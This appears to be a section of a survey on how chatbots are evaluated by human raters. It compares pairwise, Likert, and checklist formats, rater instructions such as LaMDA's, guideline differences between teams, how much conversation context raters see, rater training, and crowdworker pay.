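*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that raters who pick the better of two conversations don't have to keep the same standard from one conversation to the next, as they would when giving numerical scores.

The simplest comparison shows a crowdworker a fixed conversation and two possible next lines. This is quick and cheap, but it can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself over a longer conversation. Smith and colleagues used a live conversation instead. The worker chats with what looks like one partner, and after each message sees two possible replies in random order, one from each chatbot. The worker picks one and types a reason, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply.

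The output is the share of choices each chatbot won, which the researchers can break down by position in the conversation. When they compared a large version of Facebook's BlenderBot with a small one, the large version won only 26% of the choices for the first reply, probably because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. Its share for later replies was between 38% and 62%, a change that a single score at the end would not have shown.

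The weakness of this format is that each chatbot has to continue from lines the other may have written. This may hide a chatbot's habit of returning to the same subject, because some of its earlier replies were left out of the conversation.

### Choosing between two conversations

Li and colleagues designed ACUTE-Eval to combine the ease of comparison with a view of the whole conversation. They first collect conversations between people and each chatbot. A different person, the rater, then sees two of these conversations side by side, one from each chatbot, with the chatbots' lines in color and the people's lines in gray. The rater answers one question by choosing one chatbot, and is strongly encouraged to give a reason. The result is the percentage of comparisons each chatbot wins.

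A team with a new chatbot can compare its conversations with those another laboratory has already collected from an older chatbot, without having anyone talk to the older one again.

Li and colleagues chose their questions by trying 13 wordings on pairs of conversations in which a person should clearly beat a weak chatbot. For engagingness, 87.5% of answers agreed when people were asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", compared with 82.5% for "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" For interestingness, agreement was 86.7% with the best wording but only 69.6% when people were asked which speaker was more boring. Each wording had only about 20 answers, all about a single hand-picked pair of conversations, so one answer could change the result by about 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues also note that high agreement doesn't guarantee that people understood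 the question as intended.

They then compared seven chatbots and human speakers on engagingness. The results put all eight in a consistent order, with people first, and broadly agreed with Likert scores from earlier papers. In a second test, with four chatbots that discuss topics from Wikipedia, differences were statistically significant in 8 of 10 pairings using ACUTE-Eval, compared with 6 using the earlier Likert scores.

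This supports the claim that ACUTE-Eval is more sensitive, but the second test includes an exception. One chatbot, which picked its replies from a stored collection without consulting Wikipedia, did as well as people in ACUTE-Eval, where people won 48% of the comparisons. In the Likert scores, people led the same chatbot by 1.2 points, twice the largest gap between any two chatbots. The Likert scores came from separate studies, so the format may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

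To save money, researchers can have each chatbot talk to itself and show raters these self-chats. In Li and colleagues' test, self-chats produced the same ranking as conversations with people, except for one chatbot by the company Hugging Face, which quickly broke down when it talked to itself. It won 55% of comparisons against a simple baseline when raters saw conversations with people, but only 26% when they saw self-chats. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) made a sensible compromise, using self-chats for some early design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

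The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of chatbots, because n chatbots form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The eight speakers in the engagingness test needed 28 sets of comparisons, whereas a Likert study would have needed eight sets of ratings. Comparisons also measure only relative quality, so a chatbot can win 80% of them and still be unpleasant to talk to if its rivals are worse.

### Five formats on the same chatbots

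Smith and colleagues tested five formats on closely related chatbots. They compared the standard BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length, with the same model without the minimum length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit but not further trained on conversations. The table gives the percentage of match-ups that the standard BlenderBot won on the question of which chatbot or reply the rater preferred. For formats that show one chatbot at a time, the researchers simulated match-ups by drawing ratings at random.

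| Format | No minimum length | Smaller model | No dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Choice between two conversations with people | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Choice between two self-chats | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| One chatbot, ticks for each reply | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| One chatbot, rating from 1 to 5 at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

The highest figure in each column comes from a different format. Choosing between replies worked best against the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made less sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this flaw is obvious to someone who sees a better reply next to the bad one during a conversation. It may be much less obvious to someone reading two finished transcripts. The difference was even larger when the question was which speaker sounded more human, with 93% for choices between replies and 54% for choices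 between conversations with people.

The 93% is partly due to the team's counting rule, which left out the first reply and gave each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the remaining replies. Under this rule, a chatbot that wins three of the five replies in every conversation scores 100% instead of 60%. A plain count of all choices gives 80%, which is still higher than any other format but much closer to the 71% for ratings at the end. The rule also makes results less stable. Across 45-minute blocks of work, it raised the standard deviation of the win rate from 8 to 24 points for the comparison with the smaller model.

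Smith and colleagues suggest that the minimum length has a larger effect in comparisons because longer replies stand out side by side. Workers who chose the chatbot with longer replies often gave reasons with words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the other chatbot wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". Most people talk to one chatbot at a time, so the 58% from separate ratings may be closer to how much the extra length matters to them than the larger gap from comparisons.

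The results for the smaller model are hard to interpret. The researchers expected the standard BlenderBot to be better, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive format. But an earlier comparison of self-chats had found no significant difference between these two models. If people have no preference, a win rate of 49% is more accurate than one of 60%. The ratings at the end also came from only about 68 conversations per chatbot, so gaps of a few points mean little.

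Comparisons took about six hours of work for each pair of chatbots and each question. Separate ratings took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions: preference, humanness and interestingness. Evaluating two chatbots on all three therefore took about 18 hours with comparisons and 9 with separate ratings. But the comparisons were more repeatable. In blocks of 45 minutes, win rates from self-chats had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points, compared with 14 to 16 points for ratings given at the end.

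Another advantage of separate ratings was that workers answered the three questions differently. They saw all three together, and said they liked about 70% of the standard BlenderBot's replies but found only 44% interesting. When workers chose between replies, they answered one question throughout, and the win rates for the three questions were similar. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions side by side helps workers tell them apart.

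### Checklists of named behaviors

Developers can't tell from a low rating what went wrong. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, therefore asked raters to report what a chatbot did. In their method, ABC-Eval, raters read a conversation next to a definition and examples of a behavior, and tick a box under each chatbot reply that shows it. In one of the examples for antisocial behavior, a speaker says they are an artist and the other replies "You must be poor then".

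There are 16 labels. Ten mark faults:

- being hard to understand
- being antisocial
- contradicting itself
- contradicting the other speaker
- repeating information
- ignoring what the other speaker said
- bringing in irrelevant information
- getting facts wrong
- violating common sense
- misreading emotions

The other six mark good or neutral behaviors, such as using a fact correctly, showing empathy, following up on a remark, changing the subject, or talking about its own preferences or life. The researchers split the labels into eight tasks because raters in a pilot study found it hard to keep many labels in mind at once. The score for each label is the percentage of replies that show the behavior.

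To compare formats, trained crowdworkers from the company SurgeHQ judged 400 conversations that 46 students had held with four chatbots. Each conversation was about 30 messages long. The crowdworkers used the checklist, rated each reply from 1 to 5, rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and chose between pairs of conversations. The last three formats covered the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality.

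Two crowdworkers judged each of 100 conversations, and they agreed more on most checklist labels than on most ratings or comparisons. This may be because a rater can check the transcript for contradictions but has to use their own judgment to decide whether a chatbot's consistency deserves a 3 or a 4.

The researchers measured sensitivity by counting how many of the six pairs of chatbots each label could separate at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The averages below are calculated from their counts.

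| Format | Labels | Average pairs separated | Range | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 16 | 3.31 | 0–6 | 25.6 per conversation |
| Rating of each reply | 8 | 3.25 | 1–5 | 19.9 per conversation |
| Rating of each conversation | 8 | 2.25 | 1–3 | 2.8 per conversation |
| Choice between conversations | 8 | 0.75 | 0–2 | 4.4 per comparison |

On average, the checklist did no better than rating each reply, but it did better on particular labels. Counting self-contradictions separated five of the six pairs of chatbots, while rating consistency separated two. Counting factual errors separated all six, while rating how informative each reply was separated four. For relevance, ratings were at least as good as the checklist. Some labels also pick up differences in behavior that may not show which chatbot is better. The label for changing the subject separated five pairs, but changing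 the subject more often may make a chatbot better or worse.

The poor result for comparisons seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found them more sensitive than Likert ratings. The small number of comparisons probably explains much of the conflict. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot must win at least 23, or 72%, to be significantly ahead in the test that Finch and colleagues used. In Li and colleagues' 28 pairings on engagingness, the largest winning share was 71%. Comparisons need many more judgments to detect such differences, because each one yields only a winner. Finch and colleagues' raters also answered eight questions about every pair and could call a tie, whereas ACUTE-Eval asks one question and requires a choice.

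At $20 an hour, labeling 400 conversations with all 16 checklist labels would cost about $3,400, compared with about $370 for rating each conversation as a whole. The researchers dropped some labels, which reduced the time per conversation from 25.6 to 15.2 minutes.

In return, developers learn what to fix. The four chatbots violated common sense in about 15% to 20% of their replies, or two or three times in a conversation with 15 chatbot replies. Fewer than 1% of replies were hard to understand, so there was little to gain from working on that. Together, the checklist labels also explained more of the students' own ratings of conversation quality than the labels of any other format.

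A checklist covers only the behaviors its designers thought of. To turn the counts into an overall judgment, someone still has to decide, for example, whether one insult is worse than five repetitions. The results also come from four chatbots available in 2021 and a single group of raters.

In a later paper, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, the same team (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) had chatbot developers and a new group of students judge many of the same conversations. Likert ratings showed similar differences between chatbots for every group except the developers, whose ratings showed larger differences. When raters chose between conversations instead, the results depended more on the group. This is evidence against the idea that comparison removes the effects of personal standards, although there were only three developers and eight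 new students. For single conversations, neither format produced much agreement between groups.

### What each format suits

Ratings of whole conversations suit a team that wants a cheap overall score for several chatbots, as long as it collects all the ratings together. Finch and colleagues recommend using them to measure overall quality and adding checklist labels for the strengths and weaknesses the team wants to study. Sliders are useful when each rater sees several chatbots, because the team can then correct for harsh and lenient raters.

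Comparisons work well for deciding between two versions of a chatbot. If the weaker version is likely to give replies that don't fit the conversation, raters choosing between replies should notice quickly. If the difference builds up slowly, as with repetition, raters need to see whole conversations. Smith and colleagues also tried a mixture, with one choice between replies for every five choices between self-chats. It was a reasonable compromise but never the best option, giving 80% on preference for the length comparison, 54% for size and 69% for dialogue training.

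### Formats in 2025 and 2026

All of these formats remain in use for chatbots built on large language models, often in combination. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of health chatbots, had raters answer "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" to questions about clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and record a voice note explaining each answer. The project also compared its three models in pairs. In *FACE* (Joko and Hasibi, 2026), people gave 20,962 labels to 467 conversations with recommendation systems. They rated each reply for relevance and interestingness, and each whole conversation for understanding, efficiency, task completion and overall impression.

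Many comparisons now let raters show how sure they are. In *HAL* (2026), which tests a way of making models sound more human, participants chatted with two models side by side, then chose one of five answers ranging from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B", with a tie in the middle. *HEART* (2026) uses a five-point preference scale for replies to people in distress, with 15 raters for every comparison. These scales keep some of the information that a plain choice loses, but raters may again differ in how readily they choose the extreme answers.

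Ties can be common when systems are close. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), Prolific workers compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose "About the same" in 22% of ratings. Two workers judging the same pair agreed 47% of the time, or 65% when neither chose a tie. The study's two LLM judges chose ties in only 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A judge that rarely chooses ties can make two systems look more different than people find them.

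Comparisons can be less reliable than other formats for these newer systems too. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters matched on about 75% of yes-or-no labels but 58% of choices between two options. After correction for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing, agreement between pairs of raters was 0.38 to 0.51 for the labels and −0.02 to 0.23 for the choices.

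Likert scales are still common when participants rate their own conversations. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which studies chatbots that adapt to how much a person knows, had participants rate accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction from 1 to 5, with several questions for each. The old problem of raters having different standards also arises with LLM judges. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), LLM judges often gave higher scores than people did, so the researchers mainly compared how the LLM judges and people ranked the models. The rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.545.

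Researchers face the same choice of format when writing instructions for LLM judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests judges that score one conversation from 0 to 10 and judges that pick the more successful of two. For audio recordings, the judges compare short overlapping snippets, and the conversation that wins more snippets wins overall, however narrow its lead. Smith and colleagues applied the same winner-takes-all rule to single replies.

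## What raters are told: instructions, examples and training

Two teams can ask raters the same question in the same format and still get different scores, because the instructions may differ on what the question means and what raters should do when they are unsure. Google published the full instructions for LaMDA's three quality questions, which are only about 250 words long.

### LaMDA's instructions

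Raters see a short conversation between A and B and judge B's latest reply. Thoppilan and colleagues told raters that all the conversations were "hypothetical" and did not come from real users, and the instructions never mention a chatbot. They don't explain this choice, but it may reassure raters that they aren't reading anyone's private messages. It also gives raters no reason to reject a reply about B's children on the grounds that a computer program can't have any.

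Raters also had to assume that the lines on the screen were everything A and B had ever said to each other. If B asked how A's exam went and nobody had mentioned an exam, a rater couldn't excuse the question by supposing that A had brought it up the week before.

Raters judge sensibleness by deciding whether the reply is "completely reasonable in context", so one odd phrase is enough for a no. The instructions give no examples of replies that do or don't make sense.

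Of the three questions, only the one on specificity has an example. It gives two replies to the same remark about loving tennis, "That's nice" and one about Roger Federer, so raters can see that the difference lies in the reply. Raters also learn why "That's nice" fails and can apply that reason to other replies. But few people would get this pair wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues give a harder case in the body of their paper. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" is not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is, although it adds little more than the name of the topic. The raters' instructions omit this case and tell them to reject any reply that seems "at all generic", so some raters would probably have rejected the second reply.

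Interestingness, like sensibleness, has no example, although people probably differ more about what is witty than about what makes sense.

### What to do when in doubt

For each question, raters who are unsure are told to choose the negative answer ("Does not make sense", "Not specific" or "Not interesting"). An answer of "maybe" also counts as no.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Five raters judge 100 replies from each of two chatbots, and a reply counts as sensible if at least three say yes. All five find 70 of Chatbot X's replies sensible and 10 not sensible. On each of the other 20, two raters are sure the reply makes sense, one is sure it doesn't, and two are in doubt. For Chatbot Y, all five find 75 replies sensible and 20 not sensible, and they split in the same way on each of the other 5.

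| Rule for raters in doubt | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answer no, as for LaMDA | 70% | 75% |
| Answer yes | 90% | 80% |

An unclear reply gets two yes votes and fails under LaMDA's rule, but gets four and passes under the opposite rule. This changes which chatbot scores higher, even though the raters' opinions of the replies are the same. Because the three questions are chained, the effect carries over to specificity and interestingness.

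A strict rule suits developers who want to find faults, but it means that LaMDA's sensibleness score is the share of replies that most raters found clearly sensible. People may accept a larger share in conversation.

Mousavi and colleagues offer "I don't know" as a third answer. They argue that forcing a choice produces unreliable judgments, because some replies remain ambiguous even to experts. Raters who answer "I don't know" for most criteria must type an explanation. Raters who decide that a reply does not fit its context can choose a reason from a list, such as that it is generic or contradicts the conversation, which separates faults that a plain "no" would mix together. This protocol takes more work, and the researchers still have to decide how "I don't know" affects the score.

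Finch and colleagues handled antisocial replies differently, telling unsure raters to judge whether most people would find the reply "shockingly inappropriate in its context". This gives everyone the same standard, but raters have to guess what other people think. If a reply offends only a small group, a rater who belongs to that group might have to accept it.

### Factual errors, with and without a search

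LaMDA's raters are told to answer that a reply does not make sense if it is "factually wrong", but the instructions for the quality questions don't ask them to look anything up.

Thoppilan and colleagues include a conversation that shows why this is a problem. In a reply about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, LaMDA's first draft includes the claim that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. This sounds plausible, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. A rater who knows art history would reject the draft, but one who has never heard of Gascoigne might accept it, or might feel unsure and follow the rule for doubt. Any of these choices would follow the instructions, so the sensibleness label catches only the errors that raters notice or suspect.

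For groundedness, raters first decide whether the conversation is understandable, then whether B's reply contains any factual claim. A single claim or a web link is enough for a yes. Claims about A, B or people the public wouldn't recognize don't count. Raters who are unsure should answer yes, and those who answer no must type a justification. Both rules make doubtful replies more likely to be checked.

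Raters then have to use a search tool to verify "each and every factual claim". If a link in the reply doesn't open, they should mark the reply as incorrect. The rules for disputed claims overlap. Raters should answer no if a claim is not the general consensus, but "Not Sure" if it is debated or if a consensus is hard to find. The overlap may have little effect on the score, since neither answer marks the reply as correct.

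A rater who followed these instructions would probably find the mistake about Miró by checking the dates. The difference between the two tasks helps explain why LaMDA scored much higher on sensibleness than groundedness, although the tests also used different conversations.

### Choosing questions by agreement

Researchers usually settle on their wording by trying it out. For LaMDA's safety questions, ten people tested several designs by labeling 25 conversations each, and the team revised the task after hearing their comments.

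The Meena team considered rater agreement when it chose its questions, and Li and colleagues used it to decide the wording of ACUTE-Eval's questions. Besides engagingness and interestingness, they tested wordings for knowledge and humanness. For knowledge, agreement was 100% when the question contrasted a knowledgeable speaker with an ignorant one, and 89% for "Which speaker is more knowledgeable?" For humanness, agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.

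These differences are weak evidence. With only about 20 answers per wording, even the largest gap for interestingness could easily be due to chance. The weak chatbots that Li and colleagues compared with people also repeated themselves a lot, which crowdworkers are known to dislike. A rater could pick out the person on every question just by noticing the repetition. The winning question about interest may therefore be the one that best draws attention to repetition, and might not be the best for comparing two good chatbots. Still, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* reused the exact wordings because Li and colleagues had chosen them for high agreement.

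One objection is that this way of choosing questions favors easy ones over important ones. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a reply contains a verb, but their answers wouldn't help anyone judge whether the chatbot is worth talking to. A study by Finch and colleagues gives this objection some support. Students' ratings of their conversations with a chatbot were closely related to how well it understood emotions, while its use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. Empathy is fairly subjective, so a team that keeps only questions with high agreement might drop something that matters a great deal to people.

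The usual reply is that raters who disagree strongly may be answering different questions, which makes an average of their answers hard to interpret. Adiwardana and colleagues also checked whether their two simple questions had missed much. They asked crowdworkers a vaguer question, whether each reply looked like something a person might say. Across chatbots and human speakers, SSA, the average of the scores on the two simple questions, accounted for 96% of the variation in these judgments. However, the systems differed widely in quality, so many reasonable questions would probably have ranked them in a similar order.

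Finch and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to make an important question more precise. For emotional understanding, their checklist has separate labels for showing empathy and for misreading someone's feelings. In general, raters agreed more on such labels than on numerical ratings, and the labels were better at predicting the students' ratings. Agreement is useful for choosing between two wordings of the same question, but it is a poor guide to which qualities are worth measuring.

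### Six guidelines for the same three qualities

A team can also raise agreement by adding rules for difficult cases. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested whether different teams would arrive at the same rules. The title compares these rules to common law, which builds on earlier cases and differs between countries.

Six pairs of researchers received the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. They rated replies from several chatbots, and from people, on scales from 1 to 5. In two of the pairs, each researcher rated 50 replies alone, then discussed the differences with their partner for up to 30 minutes. They rated the same replies again in a new order until their Cohen's kappa averaged at least 0.7, then moved on to new ones. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and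 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The other four pairs rated new replies in every round, and none reached 0.7. Each pair then wrote a guideline for crowdworkers.

The pairs took similar approaches to appropriateness, but they interpreted "information content" very differently. The table shows how the last four pairs' guidelines affected the ratings of replies from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The ranks are out of ten sets of replies, including one written by people.

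| Guideline | What raises the information score | GPT-3's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 3 | More separate pieces of information | 2.77 | Joint last |
| Group 4 | Making sense, fitting the conversation and adding something new | 4.31 | 1st |
| Group 5 | Reasoning, without repetition or contradiction | 4.20 | 4th |
| Group 6 | Length, and how much the reply alone reveals about the conversation | 2.56 | 9th |

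GPT-3 ranked first of these chatbots for appropriateness under all four guidelines, but a claim about how informative it is would depend on who wrote the guideline.

Groups 3 and 6 judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, so a word-for-word copy of an earlier line in the conversation could score well. Groups 4 and 5 gave such copies lower scores. Group 5 also gave higher scores for contractions, suitable emojis and expressions of surprise.

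Crowdworkers agreed most when they used Group 4's guideline, with an average kappa of 0.52 across the three qualities of appropriateness, information and humanlikeness. But this guideline hardly separates the qualities. It lists combinations of scores for appropriateness and information, then uses much the same conditions for humanlikeness. Under it, GPT-3 averaged 4.54, 4.31 and 4.53, and a small version of BlenderBot averaged 2.24, 1.95 and 2.17. Under Group 3's guideline, GPT-3 averaged 4.75, 2.77 and 4.86. A team that chose among the six guidelines by agreement would pick the one that separates the qualities least.

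Two researchers' shared understanding was also hard to pass on in writing. The researchers who wrote Group 1's guideline had reached the agreement threshold of 0.7, but the crowdworkers who used it averaged only 0.22, even though the team had selected them for agreeing with the researchers in a trial. The crowdworkers had a table of definitions and a few examples, but had not taken part in the researchers' discussions of many cases.

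Crowdworkers in Groups 3 to 6 agreed more, on average, with people who had the same guideline than with people who had a different one. Average agreement was 0.42 versus 0.38 for appropriateness, 0.31 versus 0.22 for information, and 0.37 versus 0.22 for humanlikeness.

Lee and colleagues kept the starting definitions vague on purpose, so the groups may have diverged more than teams that begin with detailed ones. The study covers only three qualities, and Lee and colleagues were themselves the researchers in the pairs. But published papers define these qualities in many different ways, so the problem does not come only from the experiment. Lee and colleagues recommend that teams publish their full guidelines and record the discussions that led to them.

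### How much of the conversation raters see

Raters' judgments also depend on how much of the conversation before the reply they see. Long conversations are tiring to read, so some researchers show only part of them. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how showing less of the conversation affects the labels.

The study used 40 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another, and had crowdworkers judge the recommender's replies as if they came from a chatbot. Some workers saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part of it and some saw all of it. In one task, workers judged whether the recommended movie fitted the request. In the other, they rated the reply as very, somewhat or not useful, and also saw what the person looking for a movie wrote next.

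When workers couldn't see the earlier lines of the conversation, they gave more positive labels on both questions. Siro and colleagues suggest this was because the workers had no evidence against the reply. For example, if someone asks for "another one like that", almost any movie could fit. A rule like LaMDA's, which counts doubtful cases as no, might make the labels more negative instead.

The team also tried three substitutes for the full conversation. One was the person's first request, which a simple program found by looking for phrases such as "recommend me". The other two were a summary of the conversation and a statement of what the person wanted, both written by the language model GPT-4. The table gives the agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

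| What workers saw before the reply | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier lines | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The person's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the person wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

More context helped workers rate relevance, but they agreed less on usefulness when they saw the full history. That history can conflict with the person's reaction. For example, the recommender might suggest a movie that has already come up, and the person might say they will watch it. The suggestion looks redundant to a worker who has read the earlier lines, but the person seems happy with it.

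Higher agreement does not show that the labels are right. The people who had asked for recommendations never rated them, so there was no way to check. Showing raters only the first request may work so well because people in these conversations usually wanted the same kind of movie throughout. If someone changes their mind halfway through, raters who see only the first request could all agree on the wrong label.

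The amount of context also changed individual labels. The usefulness labels workers gave replies without seeing any earlier lines matched the labels given with the whole conversation in view 15% of the time. Labels picked at random from three options would match about a third of the time, so the context seems to have changed the answers systematically. Scores from two studies may therefore not be comparable if one shows raters more of the conversation, even if both ask the same questions.

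### Training raters with feedback

Raters who receive only written instructions have to discover their misunderstandings on their own. Finch and colleagues added a training session for each of the eight tasks for their checklist of chatbot behaviors.

The instructions for each task describe what counts as the behavior and what doesn't. For example, if a speaker says a friend took them to the aquarium, replying that the friend "sounds annoying" counts as antisocial because it belittles someone the speaker cares about. Replying "You're crazy" to someone who says pizza is the best food doesn't count, because the reply mainly expresses a different opinion.

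Raters then label three practice conversations. After each one, they see where their labels differ from the researchers' and read an explanation. The third conversation is also a test. Raters pass if they mislabel at most one reply for the two tasks on antisocial and hard-to-understand replies, and at most two for each of the other six tasks.

The researchers built the practice conversations around labeling mistakes from earlier trials. They listed cases that should and shouldn't get each label, focusing on replies that several people had labeled wrongly. They then chose real conversations with a chatbot and rewrote them to cover the whole list.

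It is unclear how much the training helped. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also corrected for chance but works for more than two raters. In the first trial, raters applied four to nine labels at once, and alpha was only 0.18. In the second, with one to four labels per task, it rose to 0.49. Part of this increase came from having more graduate students among the raters, but agreement among graduate students alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The training began in the third trial, with four undergraduates. Their alpha was 0.43, and for those who passed it was 0.45, a difference too small to mean much with so few raters. There is better evidence that giving raters fewer labels at a time improves agreement.

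Training can also teach raters to copy the researchers' opinions. If the researchers have a narrow idea of empathy, raters who pass the training will tend to share it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the idea is sound. Comparing the labels with judgments from people who never took the training helps check for this. The checklist predicted how the students, who had not taken the training, rated their own conversations, which is evidence that the labels captured more than the researchers' preferences.

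### Guidelines for rating AI assistants

Raters have to weigh qualities that can conflict. If a user asks for a convincing article supporting a false claim, the reply that best follows the request may be the least truthful. Guidelines can settle such cases by ranking the qualities.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI gave raters of InstructGPT, one of its early assistants, different priorities for training and evaluation. When labeling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers considered training the model to refuse some requests, but they worried that it might also refuse harmless ones and noted that acceptable risk varies between applications. They also revised the instructions during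 the project, so early and late labels don't follow exactly the same rules.

InstructGPT's raters gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered questions about particular problems, such as harmful advice or sexual content. They then ranked four to nine replies to the same request. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values for their models, found no stated order of priorities for OpenAI's GPT-4 or its follow-up work. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether raters preferred a reply because it was more helpful or because it was safer.

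Some recent studies let raters decide how to weigh an answer's qualities. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a person, asked participants to choose the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers did not tell them that a more personal answer was better, so participants were free to find it intrusive. The drawback is that people may weigh these qualities differently from one day to the next. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favored the same answer in only 68% of them. The researchers then tested models only on comparisons where participants had called one answer "much better", because "slightly better" choices were less consistent.

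The guideline in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is also short. Machine learning experts labeled each answer "Poor", "Fair" or "Good" and scored it from 1 to 10 for overall quality, including correctness "if applicable". Truthfulness is part of quality but has no priority over style or completeness, whereas InstructGPT's final evaluations did give it priority.

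Other guidelines change with the task. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences between replies, raters had to penalize answers in the wrong language. For code, they also checked whether the answer had enough comments and followed accepted style. These rules cover problems that raters might miss if they were only told to pick the better answer, but they also mean that a preference between two coding answers means something different from a preference between two pieces of advice. The researchers also banned raters from using language models to help them decide.

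Researchers now give language models some of the same guidelines as human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave LLM judges the guideline written for its human raters, without the passages about using language models and, for judges that couldn't browse the web, about searching. The judges also received up to eight labeled examples and a description of each request, including how controversial it was and which qualities a good answer should have. Any ambiguity in the guideline can therefore affect the judges' labels as well.

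Researchers still use agreement to decide which test cases to keep. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether assistants apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations and ignore them in others. Three people judged whether each preference would be appropriate and helpful in a given situation, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. For example, they dropped cases in which an unusual layout might make a formal message easier for some people to read but seem inappropriate to others. Dropping such cases makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but the test can't measure how the model handles situations in which people disagree.

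## Who the raters are and how their work is checked

Good guidelines do little if raters don't read them, so researchers have to decide where to find raters, what to pay them and how to catch careless work.

### Where raters come from

On an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a team posts a task at a fixed price, and anyone who meets its conditions can take it. Xie and Pu (2021), in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, used Mechanical Turk to compare how well four chatbots respond to people's emotions. Workers read a short conversation and dragged each chatbot's reply into an area marked good, okay or bad. Four workers judged each of 6,000 conversations. An open platform suits work on this scale because many people can start at once, but the team knows little about them.

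A labeling company keeps its own pool of workers. The crowdworkers who used Finch and colleagues' checklist came from one such company, SurgeHQ, and had labeled language data before. Google used a similar supplier to hire the people who judged the safety of LaMDA's replies.

Researchers can recruit university students, such as the 46 who chatted with the chatbots for the checklist study. When the same team later looked for students to read and rate finished conversations, it recruited only eight after several rounds. Finch and colleagues suggest that people would much rather talk to a chatbot than rate someone else's conversation.

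Companies can also ask their own staff to talk to the chatbots. For the Meena study, 43 Google volunteers talked to Mitsuku, 29 talked to XiaoIce and 21 talked to each other. Adiwardana and colleagues chose the volunteers arbitrarily, except that those who talked to XiaoIce had to know Mandarin. The three groups hardly overlapped, so the gap between Mitsuku's score and XiaoIce's may partly reflect who talked to each chatbot.

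### Pay and working conditions

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so their hourly pay depends on how fast they work. The table shows hourly pay calculated from the published payments and typical task times.

| Task | Payment | Time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Pu, Mechanical Turk: sort replies to 10 conversations | $0.40 | about 15 minutes | $1.60 |
| Ji and colleagues, Mechanical Turk: hold and rate six conversations | $0.99 | about 40 minutes | $1.50 |
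| Finch and colleagues, SurgeHQ: rate one conversation | $0.60 | 2.8 minutes | $13 |
| Finch and colleagues, SurgeHQ: compare two conversations | $1.43 | 4.4 minutes | $19.50 |
| Müller and colleagues, Prolific: rate 10 conversations | £3.75 | about 23 minutes | £9.80 |

The two Mechanical Turk studies are from 2021 and 2022, and the Prolific study recruited its workers in December 2025 and January 2026. Finch and colleagues based their cost estimates for the checklist on $20 an hour, more than ten times what the Mechanical Turk tasks paid. Xie and Pu offered a $0.10 bonus for good work, which would raise pay to $2 an hour for a worker who took 15 minutes. A worker who finished the same task in five minutes would earn $4.80 an hour without the bonus, so workers could earn more per hour by rushing than by taking care.

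Ji and colleagues warned workers that they would reject obvious attempts to game the task. A rejected worker can lose more than the 99-cent payment, because other teams hire only people with a good record. Xie and Pu, for example, required at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%. Ji and colleagues still paid workers who failed only their statistical quality check. This is fairer to people who tried but had unusual opinions, and it removes one reason for workers to give the answers they think the researchers want.

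Some of the work is unpleasant. To collect safety data for LaMDA, Google had people try to provoke the chatbot into harmful replies while its safety filters were off. The team warned them that the chatbot might say inappropriate things, told them in a consent form that they could withdraw at any time, and assured them that it would not link what they typed to them personally. Crowdworkers then read these conversations and judged each reply against the safety rules.

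### Common checks

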